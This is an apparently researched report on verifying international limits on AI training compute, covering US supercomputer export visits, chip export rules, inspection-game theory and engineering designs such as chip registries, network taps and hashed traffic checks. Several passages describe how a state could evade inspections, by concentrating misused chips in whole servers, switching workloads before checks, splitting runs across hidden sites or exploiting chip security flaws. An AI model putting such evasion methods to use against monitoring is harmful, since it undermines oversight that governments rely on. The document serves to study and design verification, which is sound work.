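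The conditions became more standardized. In June 1991 the United States and Japan agreed that sales to risky countries would require constant monitoring by security staff, inspection of programs and limits on users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the American version. The buyer's security staff must check programs as necessary, approve each user and keep usage logs for at least two years. The buyer may not upgrade the computer or open it to remote users without permission. American officials can visit at short notice, read the logs and analyze any program. The rules cover what the computer does as well as where it is, but they rely on the buyer's own staff for daily monitoring, and most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate.

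### Visits to every exported computer

In 1996 the United States began letting manufacturers sell many fast computers without a license if they judged the buyer to be civilian. The next year, several reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. Congress then told the Commerce Department to visit every computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS that went to any of 50 countries of concern after mid-November 1997. (MTOPS are millions of theoretical operations per second.)

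The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted the first year's visits in *Export Controls* (1999).

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China had refused all visits on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when it agreed to some in a document that was not legally binding. That ruled out visits to 105 of the computers. Another 82 lacked a Chinese certificate that the agreement called for, and the Commerce Department did not require exporters to obtain one until the following year. Between February 1998 and March 1999, American officials still let 442 of 503 proposed sales to China go ahead without a license.

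Agents typically worked in teams of two and spent two or three weeks touring a country or group of countries. They noted each computer's serial number and location, asked who had remote access, and looked for signs of a military owner, such as security that seemed too strict for a business. All 104 completed visits were favorable, meaning that the agents saw the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the stated use. A further check, still unfinished, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. The visits could therefore detect a diverted computer, but it is less clear whether they could detect an unauthorized program on a computer that had not been diverted. In May 2000 testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, GAO told Congress that the visits did not verify end use.

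A wider audit, GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), looked at visits for all kinds of dual-use goods and concluded that they gave only limited assurance. Between 2000 and 2002, the Commerce Department completed 428 checks in countries of concern, covering about 6 percent of the licenses it had approved for those countries. Agents rated 82 percent of the checks favorable, but in 62 of those cases no agent had seen the item. The agents targeted riskier goods and countries, so the 82 percent is not an estimate of how many buyers complied.

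Lack of training was part of the problem. Over three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics or telecommunications. Yet about two-thirds said it was easy to check license conditions for digital computers, which suggests they were checking simple things such as location. The Commerce Department got a better result in 2003, when it gave engineers a day's training on particular chipmaking tools before sending them to inspect those tools in China. The engineers concluded that the buyer had complied. The same approach could help AI inspectors, though a data center can change its workload much faster than a factory can change its tools.

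GAO also asked 25 companies about their visits. Nine said the Americans had not asked about or tried to verify the license conditions, and only five had a copy of them. Companies that failed a check went on a watch list, but they could still get licenses. Commerce officials said no closed enforcement case had started with a visit.

### How quickly the speed limits became obsolete

These rules applied to computers above a certain speed, and the government kept raising it.

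| Date | Speed (MTOPS) | What the limit meant |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 7,000 | License needed for civilian buyers in countries of concern |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| December 2003 | 190,000 | General control level for fast computers |

The 1993 figure comes from the Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers* and the last figure from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Taken as one series, the limits doubled about every 15 months, although they did not all have the same legal effect. When the licensing threshold rose in 1999, the threshold for required visits stayed at 2,000 MTOPS, so agents had to visit computers that civilian buyers could get without a license. The Commerce Department warned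 that visiting them all would soon be impossible as fast computers got cheaper, although GAO noted that the department offered no analysis of when.

GAO was also skeptical about the reasons for raising the limits. Officials said that computers at the old levels had become too common to control, but they relied on manufacturers' predictions about their next processors rather than on actual sales, according to testimony reproduced by LexisNexis Congressional Universe. Higher limits removed inspections as well as paperwork. American officials had opposed the sale of a computer to a secret Israeli site that no American could enter. The sale went ahead after the 1996 change because the computer no longer counted as a supercomputer and needed no security plan (Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*).

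Exported computers could also become faster after delivery. In 1994 IBM installed a computer capable of 1.4 billion operations a second at an Indian institute, and by June 1997 it had upgraded the machine to 5.8 billion, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*. Buyers could also connect many ordinary computers into a fast one, as India had done with the Param. In April 2006 the US government adopted a new measure of performance and removed the section of its rules on fast computers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

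The speed limits rose as fast computers became common, whereas an AI training cap would have to fall over time. An AI agreement would need a schedule for revising its limits, preferably one that isn't based on the industry's sales forecasts.

### Today's checks on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that over 450,000 were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill 45 sites of 10,000 chips each. Commerce officials still make end-use checks, the successors of the visits that GAO audited. Exporters of fast computers to countries of concern must also still report serial numbers and buyers under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 743.2 High performance computers*.

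The closest current equivalent to a safeguard plan is the validated end-user program, which lets approved foreign companies receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. In October 2024 the Commerce Department extended it to data centers. The rule (Federal Register 2024) requires applicants to accept on-site reviews by American officials, who can look for misuse of the computing power as well as missing chips. Applicants must also describe how they log activity and how much computation each use needs. The host government must also give assurances, and approved data centers report twice a year.

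This goes further than the 1998 visits because reviewers can check customers and planned uses against logs. It still depends on the company's own records, and reviewers cannot tell from a customer's name what the customer is computing. An older branch of the program covered buyers in China, and in 2008 the Government Accountability Office warned that problems with it might limit the department's ability to ensure proper use of exported chipmaking equipment.

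A rule in force since 19 November 2026 also concerns who uses the chips. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers, in any country, that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). An inspector who found every chip at its declared address still could not tell whether anyone had violated this rule. The evidence would be in customer accounts, and a Chinese company might rent through an intermediary.

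Location checks could reduce inspectors' travel. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than 200 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* included a question for one class of data center applicants about how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country, and gave this method as an example. The question dates from a January 2025 rule, and the Commerce Department said four months later that it would not enforce that rule, so the question is weak evidence of a working system.

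The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of exported chips, and inspections, company statements or timed signals would all be acceptable, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defense law. Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for. Random visits would be better, and the bill's wording does not rule them out.

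### A seller's conditions and a treaty between equals

The export cases show that some inspection of computers is practical. Two agents can find a machine and read its serial number, and India accepted foreign security around a working supercomputer for years. Soviet officials seemed willing to let IBM's accounting software monitor Intourist's computers. But the buyers accepted these terms to get something they could not easily make. If they refused, the seller could withhold the computer or, later, spare parts.

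The United States and China would have less of this leverage over each other in an AI treaty, especially as China makes more of its own chips. Inspectors would also be checking unfamiliar hardware, whereas IBM's staff checked machines IBM had designed. The secrets in a hotel booking system or a monsoon forecast were also worth much less than a frontier model. And the United States did not open its own weapons laboratories in return, so these cases are weak evidence of what access it would give Chinese inspectors to an American AI company.

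The United States also varies its export conditions by buyer. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it let the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there buy AI chips without licenses, citing the country's help against Iran. An exporter can make such an exception for a friendly country, but a treaty partner would expect the same rules to apply to both sides.

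Of these cases, China's refusal to allow visits before 1998 comes closest to a dispute between equals. China lost little by refusing, because American companies wanted the sales and the US government kept allowing them. Under a treaty, each side could respond to a refusal by closing its own data centers to the other's inspectors, though both would then have less information.

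## What theory says about detection, secrecy and deterrence

China could refuse visits to exported computers because it had little to lose by refusing. Theorists have tried to work out when cheating stops benefiting a state, and why states turn down inspections that would seem to help them. Their answers are precise because the states in their models are much simpler than real ones.

### How many chips to check

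Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large data center, so they would have to pick some at random. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) plans a search for nuclear warheads hidden among satellites, but its formula works equally well for chips. The chance of finding nothing is approximately:

(1 − κf)^D

Here f is the share of items that inspectors check, D is the number of violating items, and κ is the chance that checking a violating item reveals the violation.

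Suppose 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are working on a forbidden training run, and a check always recognizes a misused chip. If inspectors check 300 chips, the fraction checked, f, is 0.003. The chance of finding no misused chips is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or 5 percent, so inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The size of the site hardly matters if the share of misused chips stays the same. At a site with a million chips, 10,000 of them misused, 300 checks would give almost the same chance of detection.

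The table keeps the site at 100,000 chips and adds the training times from the H100 assumptions used earlier.

| Misused chips | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 percent | 300 | 10 months |
| 100 | 26 percent | 2,950 | 8 years |
| 10 | 3 percent | 25,900 | 80 years |
| 1 | 0.3 percent | 95,000 | 800 years |

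Sampling is poor at detecting small violations, but under this cap small violations also take a long time. Inspectors who checked a new sample of 300 chips every month would have a 97 percent chance of catching a 100-chip violation within a year, with seven years of the run still remaining.

A violator would attack the assumptions behind these figures. If a check recognized a misused chip only half the time, 300 checks would give a 78 percent chance of catching the violation, and inspectors would need 600 to restore the chance to 95 percent. Chips that train a model together are also housed together, commonly eight to a server. If the violator filled whole servers, and inspectors saved time by checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers, they would check 304 chips but make only 38 independent picks, and their chance of catching the violation would fall to 32 percent. The figures also assume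 that the operator can't switch workloads before the check, and they don't cover hidden clusters, which aren't on the list from which inspectors draw their sample.

### When the risk of detection is enough

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the mathematics of inspection to work on arms control in the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model of two parties with opposed aims. The inspector wants to deter violations or, failing that, to detect them quickly, while the inspected party may want to violate the rule without being caught. Each chooses its best plan knowing that the other is doing the same.

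Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two months, a violation takes one month, and a visit catches only a violation in progress. If the inspector always comes in the first month, the violator can wait for the second and escape detection, but if the inspector picks the month by tossing a coin, the violator faces a 50 percent risk in either month. Unpredictable timing therefore makes detection more likely with the same number of visits.

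Whether that risk is enough depends on what the violator could gain and lose. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance of detection, G is the gain from an undetected violation, and L is the penalty, measured as how much worse off a violator is if caught than if undetected. Engineering studies mostly focus on p. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, address detection but leave open what response would deter a violator.

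*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates the chance of detection needed to deter cheating on a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. On an arbitrary scale, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught. If it is caught, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. Cheating undetected therefore gains a country 0.7 over keeping the pause, and being caught leaves it 2.2 worse off than cheating undetected, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it.

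That figure is surprisingly low, but a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68 percent of the time. A government that thinks its rival may be reckless would want a much higher chance of detection. The chance also has to be at least 32 percent for every way of cheating. If inspectors would catch only 20 percent of hidden clusters, as in the earlier example, Gan's violator would build a hidden cluster.

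In this model, the penalty for a violation is that the other side restarts its own program, which requires no court or Security Council vote. This deters a violator only if it believes the other side will restart. Gan also replaces the example's mild risks with an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than rejoin the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower for the first six months, until safety research has made a race less dangerous.

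The gain from violating an agreement depends on what governments believe about AI. A government that expected a short lead to bring permanent dominance might accept almost any penalty. However, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the more an agreement reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, the more a state loses by abandoning it, which makes the agreement more stable.

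### False alarms and shrinking deadlines

Gan assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. If they sometimes do, honesty becomes less attractive, and the condition changes to:

p × L > G + a × H

a is the chance of a false alarm, and H is how much an honest country loses from one. If a false alarm also ends Gan's pause, H is 1.5, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0. A 10 percent chance of a false alarm then raises the required chance of detection from 32 to 39 percent, and a 30 percent chance raises it to 52 percent.

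Frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If each monthly check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest country has a 71 percent chance of at least one within two years. Requiring a second, independent check before any penalty would cut that to about 6 percent. But inspectors would then have to recognize a real violation twice, so a 90 percent chance of detection would fall to 81 percent. That seems worthwhile, provided the evidence survives until the second check. In the satellite study, a second inspection looks for a gamma-ray afterglow. Inspectors would need a secure record of an AI workload to check it again.

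Inspectors also have to detect violations in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models this as an inspection game with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. In Gan's model that time shrinks, because both countries keep adding computing power while development is paused. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that waited two years would need only 5.7 months. Monitoring therefore has to become faster, which makes it more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the price of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting.

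These dates are only illustrations. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and the 18.9-month figure depends partly on them. The finding that the deadline shrinks is more robust, because it assumes only growing computing power and a fixed gap between the countries. If a pause let both sides keep installing chips, its inspection intervals would have to get shorter. They would shorten more slowly if the pause also limited new chips.

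### Too much openness and too little

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the information it reveals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) makes that information central to its explanation. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually prefer a deal that leaves them equally matched for less money. A state could prove it isn't secretly cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why such deals are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse this access because it would also help an enemy.

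In one model, a state might secretly arm while another monitors it. A deal requires enough openness to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If openness ran from 0 to 100, and deterrence required at least 60 while the monitored state's safety allowed at most 40, no deal would be possible. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, there would be no upper limit on openness, and the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

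Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They made no such deal on armies or aircraft, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed its shortage of military supplies, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq, the office that hid the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate how the programs were hidden without learning how he was protected.

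In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then concluded they couldn't accept their own proposal because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same right in American weapons plants. The two sides agreed after they narrowed the access and designed a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing details of a permitted one.

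Coe and Vaynman show convincingly that governments worried about this trade-off, but their evidence for how much it mattered is less convincing. They write that the arms races in their three cases make up almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure is the total spent by countries that faced the trade-off at some point, not the amount it caused. They also claim that without the trade-off the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003. This holds only if Washington wanted to remove Saddam mainly because of the weapons. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an agreement.

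AI data centers seem to face a fairly severe version of the trade-off. Inspectors who learned enough to rule out a forbidden training run could also learn how a company trains its best models, or what military work runs on the same chips. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, inspection is less risky for civilian sites in a country with a free press, since much about them is already public. Inspection would then be less risky for American data centers than for Chinese ones, except that American companies may have more valuable models to protect.

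### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, the two sides negotiating a nuclear test ban disagreed over whether it needed three inspections a year or seven, and sampling mathematics shows why neither number was obviously right. Suppose seismographs recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and ten of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 53 percent chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 3 and 7 percent. Inspectors could have improved on these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but how much depended on what a violator could disguise.

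How easily a state could hide an underground nuclear test was in dispute. Daley describes a technique called cavity decoupling, in which a state weakens the tremor by exploding the bomb in a large underground hole. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on the local rock, the difficulty of digging the hole, and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban could assume that all of this would go well for the violator, while supporters could stress the practical difficulties. More inspections would have reduced the doubt but also given each side more chances to spy.

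Daley argues that AI verification could turn this conflict into a loop. A state worried about what inspectors might learn restricts their access to data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting the standard requires more intrusive inspections, which increases the first state's worry.

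AI software that helps inspectors spot a forbidden run could also help a rival draw sensitive conclusions from harmless-looking records. A series of reports on chip use might reveal when a company runs its experiments, especially if the rival combined them with satellite images and hiring data. The rival could also keep the reports and analyze them years later with better software, so a cautious state has to guess what future systems could infer. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that monitoring technology can make arms control harder as well as easier.

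Nobody has measured how strongly each step in Daley's loop drives the next. The INF Treaty shows that a narrower instrument can make inspection safe enough for a deal. Daley's suggestions would slow the loop. Rivals could test monitoring systems together before they negotiate, measure both what the systems detect and what they leak, and publish the range of error. Scientists took two decades to do similar work for the nuclear test ban treaty.

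The main reply to both arguments is that privacy-preserving devices could confirm one fact about a workload without revealing the model. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such a device lets inspectors reach the minimum openness while exposing less. It only has to be good enough to bring the minimum below the maximum. Daley accepts that cryptography can limit what a single check reveals, and mentions work that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks. But Daley doubts that this shows a whole regime could withstand a hostile state.

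The reply is strongest for declared data centers, where both sides could examine the device before installing it. It is much weaker for hidden ones, because inspectors who suspect an undeclared cluster have to enter a building that has no such device and might be a military base. Governments would also still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept.

### The 1946 case against relying on inspection

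The theories discussed so far assume that states keep the dangerous technology and inspectors watch them. The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by five consultants to the US State Department, rejected that arrangement for nuclear energy.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously found "no prospect of security" in a ban on nuclear weapons that relied on inspection. Peaceful and military programs would use many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to judge the owners' intentions. They would need to know as much as the operators, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle. But good scientists would not want a job looking for bad faith. The group cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and expected them to cause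 constant friction by questioning staff of every rank. Worst of all, each country would suspect its rivals of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

Their remedy was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could still run less dangerous reactors under license. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a "red light", whatever its owner said it was for, so inspectors would no longer have to prove intent. The Authority's scientists would do much of the inspecting, and because they would also be developing the technology, they would recognize new ways to misuse it.

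The Authority couldn't have defended its plants against the country they were in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized the ones on its territory, the others would still have their own.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the Acheson committee's plan to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and would not give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Even discussing the plan required sharing secret information, which Acheson's committee estimated could shorten another country's five-year bomb program by up to a year.

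Several states built secret nuclear programs despite IAEA inspections, which supports part of the 1946 argument. Inspection of declared plants has worked better than the consultants predicted, but the IAEA's full safeguards apply to states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The consultants worried mainly about rivalry between great powers, which is also the hard case for AI.

Much of the consultants' diagnosis applies to AI. Data centers are also dual-use, and inspectors from outside the leading companies would struggle to keep up with new training methods. The consultants' remedy is harder to apply. They thought the problem manageable because bombs required uranium, and wrote that it would be vastly harder if bombs could be made from clay. AI chips are something like uranium today, but less so as algorithms improve. Uranium also had few commercial uses in 1946, and one government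 owned most of the dangerous plants, whereas private companies own most AI chips and more than a billion people use the resulting products.

Spreading the plants among countries would also give less protection. If a state seized an international data center, it would get the chips there, and other countries would still have the chips in theirs. But even without a seizure, a staff member could copy the Authority's best model and take it back to their own country. The countries would also have to agree on who controlled an organization that might have the most capable AI in the world.

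The "red light" is easier to adapt, because it depends more on a clear line between permitted and forbidden activity than on international ownership. An agreement could make any unregistered cluster above a certain size a violation, whatever its chips were doing, and some proposals go further by gathering chips into a few monitored sites. Inspectors who found a hidden hall of 10,000 chips could then establish a violation without learning anything about the workload, so the owner's secrets would be much less of an obstacle. Inside registered data centers, inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were computing.

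## Engineering studies of how to inspect AI data centers

Engineers have designed several ways to find out what the chips in a data center are computing without copying the model they run. Most of these designs have not been built. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organization RAND, wrote a detailed survey after reading the literature and interviewing 18 specialists. They consider only violations that would occupy thousands of AI chips for several months.

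Inspectors may need to check four things: whether declared computations were real, whether they followed the agreement's rules, whether known data centers ran other large computations that weren't declared, and whether there are large hidden data centers. The second check is needed because a company could declare a training run truthfully and still break the rules, for instance by including banned biological data. Some agreements need fewer checks. If a state only wanted to prove that an approved model was answering its customers' questions, nobody would have to search for hidden data centers. A cap on training needs all four checks because it covers everything the state's chips do.

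### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organization, recommend that inspectors start by listing chips rather than buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. A register of every data center drawing more than a megawatt would contain thousands or tens of thousands of sites, most of them without AI chips. Visiting 10,000 sites once a year would take about three times as many field visits as the IAEA makes worldwide. Some of the sites also run classified government networks, and a state would be reluctant to open those to inspectors without a good reason.

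Tracking would begin at the factory. Inspectors would check that the plant had the capacity its owner declared, audit its stock, and use cameras to watch for unreported production. Each chip would also need a reliable identifier. Ordinary serial numbers would not be secure against a determined government, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a secret key stored in the chip or a "physical unclonable function", which uses tiny random differences from manufacturing as a fingerprint. They estimate this would take one to three years.

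Each company that handled the chip would then document its storage and transfer, and a central registry would record every new owner and location. Inspectors could check that records from the factory, the shipper and the buyer agree, just as the IAEA can compare one country's declared graphite exports with another's imports. Tracking would end only when inspectors confirmed that the owner had destroyed the chip.

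At the data center, inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the registry. Between visits, cameras would watch the racks, and monitors at the gates would check equipment going in and out, much as American inspectors did at Votkinsk. Data centers already have fences, guards and cameras, so the main change would be to share them with inspectors or let inspectors install their own. Baker and colleagues also propose that inspectors visit during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Finally, inspectors could compare the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw, though this works poorly where a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers.

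None of this accounts for the millions of chips that companies have already bought. Their owners would have to report them, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find the rest. Scher and Thiergart propose making this easier by moving chips into fewer, larger data centers, where companies could still own them and use them remotely. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments not to put AI data centers on military bases, where inspectors would have much more trouble getting in.

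Chip tracking looks like the soundest part of these proposals, because inspectors have long experience with inventories, cameras and gates. But it would miss any chips left out of the first inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly guess that a million existing chips would remain untraced, and even perfect records of new chips would not reveal where those were.

### Searching for hidden data centers

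Many buildings other than large data centers use a lot of electricity. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out. Sites with the same computing power would also get harder to find over time, because each year chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before. At that rate, the same computing power would need less than 1 megawatt after four years.

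Satellites can photograph construction and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors may pick up a building that stays at the same temperature day and night. People looking for hidden data centers can also study electricity grids, financial records and sales of cooling, power and networking equipment. Scher and Thiergart think such a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit nearer 10,000, but they were estimating what satellites can see when the owner isn't hiding anything. The higher figure seems a safer assumption when a state is concealing a site.

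The search becomes harder if a violator can spread one training run over many sites. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and suppose that splitting the run adds 30 percent to its cost. If it also added 30 percent to the time, the run would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year, instead of the ten months it would take at a single site. A government that badly wanted the model would probably accept the delay. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that a regime would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

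Spreading a run across more sites also gives searchers more to find. If they had an independent 10 percent chance of finding each of the 20 sites, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. That site's suppliers, staff and network connections could then lead them to others. The chances would not really be independent, since a way of hiding one site might work for all of them, but a scattered program would still need more buildings, and more people would have to keep it secret.

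Inspectors can ask to visit a site once its address is known. Baker and colleagues count these visits, along with satellite images and supplier records, as a supplement, because someone has to identify the right building first. They put more weight on tracking chips and on information from people who know about the site. The nuclear record supports their view, since outside information first exposed the hidden programs in Iraq, Iran and Syria.

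### Six layers of evidence about use

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people. Each layer is a set of related methods that could carry out all four checks by itself if everything in it worked. A regime with several layers could therefore survive the failure of one.

One hardware layer uses security features inside the AI chips. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could keep a signed record of each computation. "Confidential computing" protects data while a chip is working on it, so an inspector's test could run on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Chips could also be designed to stop working without a current license, which would disable them even in hidden data centers, but whoever issued the licenses could shut down another country's AI. Baker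 and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

These features could give inspectors the most detailed view of a computation, but their security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in technologies of this kind from Intel and its rival AMD. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and Epoch AI now counts about five times that many leading AI chips.

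A second layer adds network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors would compare this traffic with the work the company declared. Both sides could examine the taps beforehand, and the existing AI chips could stay in place. Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign equipment to make some of those links accessible. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but show less. If the traffic is encrypted, inspectors also need the key.

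In the remaining hardware layer, inspectors would use sensors, such as power meters, and repeat part of the company's work. During training, a company regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Inspectors would choose a stretch between two checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one, and repeat the training with the declared data and code. They would do this on a separate set of computers that both sides had secured. If the resulting model was close to the later checkpoint, the company probably did what it declared.

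Repeating the declared work does not show whether the chips did anything else, so the sensors are used to check for that. Baker and colleagues list three warning signs: the declared work seems to have taken too long, the chips used more power than it required, or their detailed power pattern does not match it. Limited precision weakens this check, because even a 1 percent error in a very large site's yearly total could hide a training run above a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

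Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler method that does not require inspectors to see any code. In training, chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas a chatbot sends out only small amounts of text. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between the group and the outside. The groups could still answer text questions but would be too poorly connected to train one large model efficiently. A single group of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The slow connections would also obstruct legitimate work with images and video, and they would limit training less if methods of training over slow connections improved.

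The three layers based on people are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. In a whistleblower program, staff could see some of what their employer had declared and would meet inspectors regularly in person, so that speaking to one would not attract suspicion. The program could offer anonymity and rewards, but would restrict the questions to compliance. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies between the accounts of people who did not intend to report anything. Intelligence agencies could work without the other state's permission.

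Baker and colleagues counted the people companies credited for their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. It would be hard to keep that many people quiet, and the lists leave out many builders and suppliers. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and AI may reduce the number of engineers such a project needs. Whistleblowing would probably also work less well in a country that severely punishes people for talking to foreigners, so one side of an agreement might learn less from it than the other.

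The six layers are not fully independent. Two of the hardware layers need secure computers to analyze evidence, and one government could control the chips, the buildings and the staff. If three independent layers each missed 30 percent of violations, together they would miss under 3 percent, but the figure would stay near 30 percent if one well-planned deception could defeat all three. The survey gives plausible answers to every problem it lists, but nobody has tested all the layers together against a hostile team.

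### Çankaya's design, step by step

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Çankaya, 2026) describes one complete system for checking how data centers are used. It is a working draft, published to attract criticism. Çankaya assumes that the two governments are rivals with excellent hackers, and that each has the full cooperation of its own companies. The design aims for equipment that fits existing data centers, takes weeks or months to deploy, and costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has shown that the design meets these goals.

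One design for inspecting AI data centers starts by drawing a boundary around a group of servers, perhaps a few hundred chips if they are used for inference. All data going in or out must pass through monitored fiber-optic cables. On each cable, a splitter made of fused glass sends a copy of the light to a tap. If a customer asks a chatbot a question, the question and answer cross the cable mixed with other traffic, and the tap receives all of it without interpreting it.

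The tap then turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectorate. The company keeps the original traffic and a log of what each batch contained. It also recalculates every hash to make sure that the inspectorate's tap is not sending out anything else. The company can't rewrite its records later, because they would no longer match the hashes that the inspectorate holds.

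Later, the inspectorate picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated room inside the data center. The company must then supply the original traffic behind those hashes, and it fails the check if anything is missing or doesn't match. Because the company can't predict which hashes the inspectorate will choose, it has to keep all its records complete and accurate, even though the inspectorate examines only a few.

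The room contains at least three separate sets of computers from different suppliers. The company's side, the inspectorate and a third party each trust a different set. Each set reconstructs the customer's question and the chatbot's answer, then runs the declared model on the question again. Rerunning the model takes fast AI chips that nobody fully trusts, so a small, simple computer gives them the question without the recorded answer, which prevents them from just returning that answer. Other software then checks whether the work followed the rule, for example whether the model was on an approved list.

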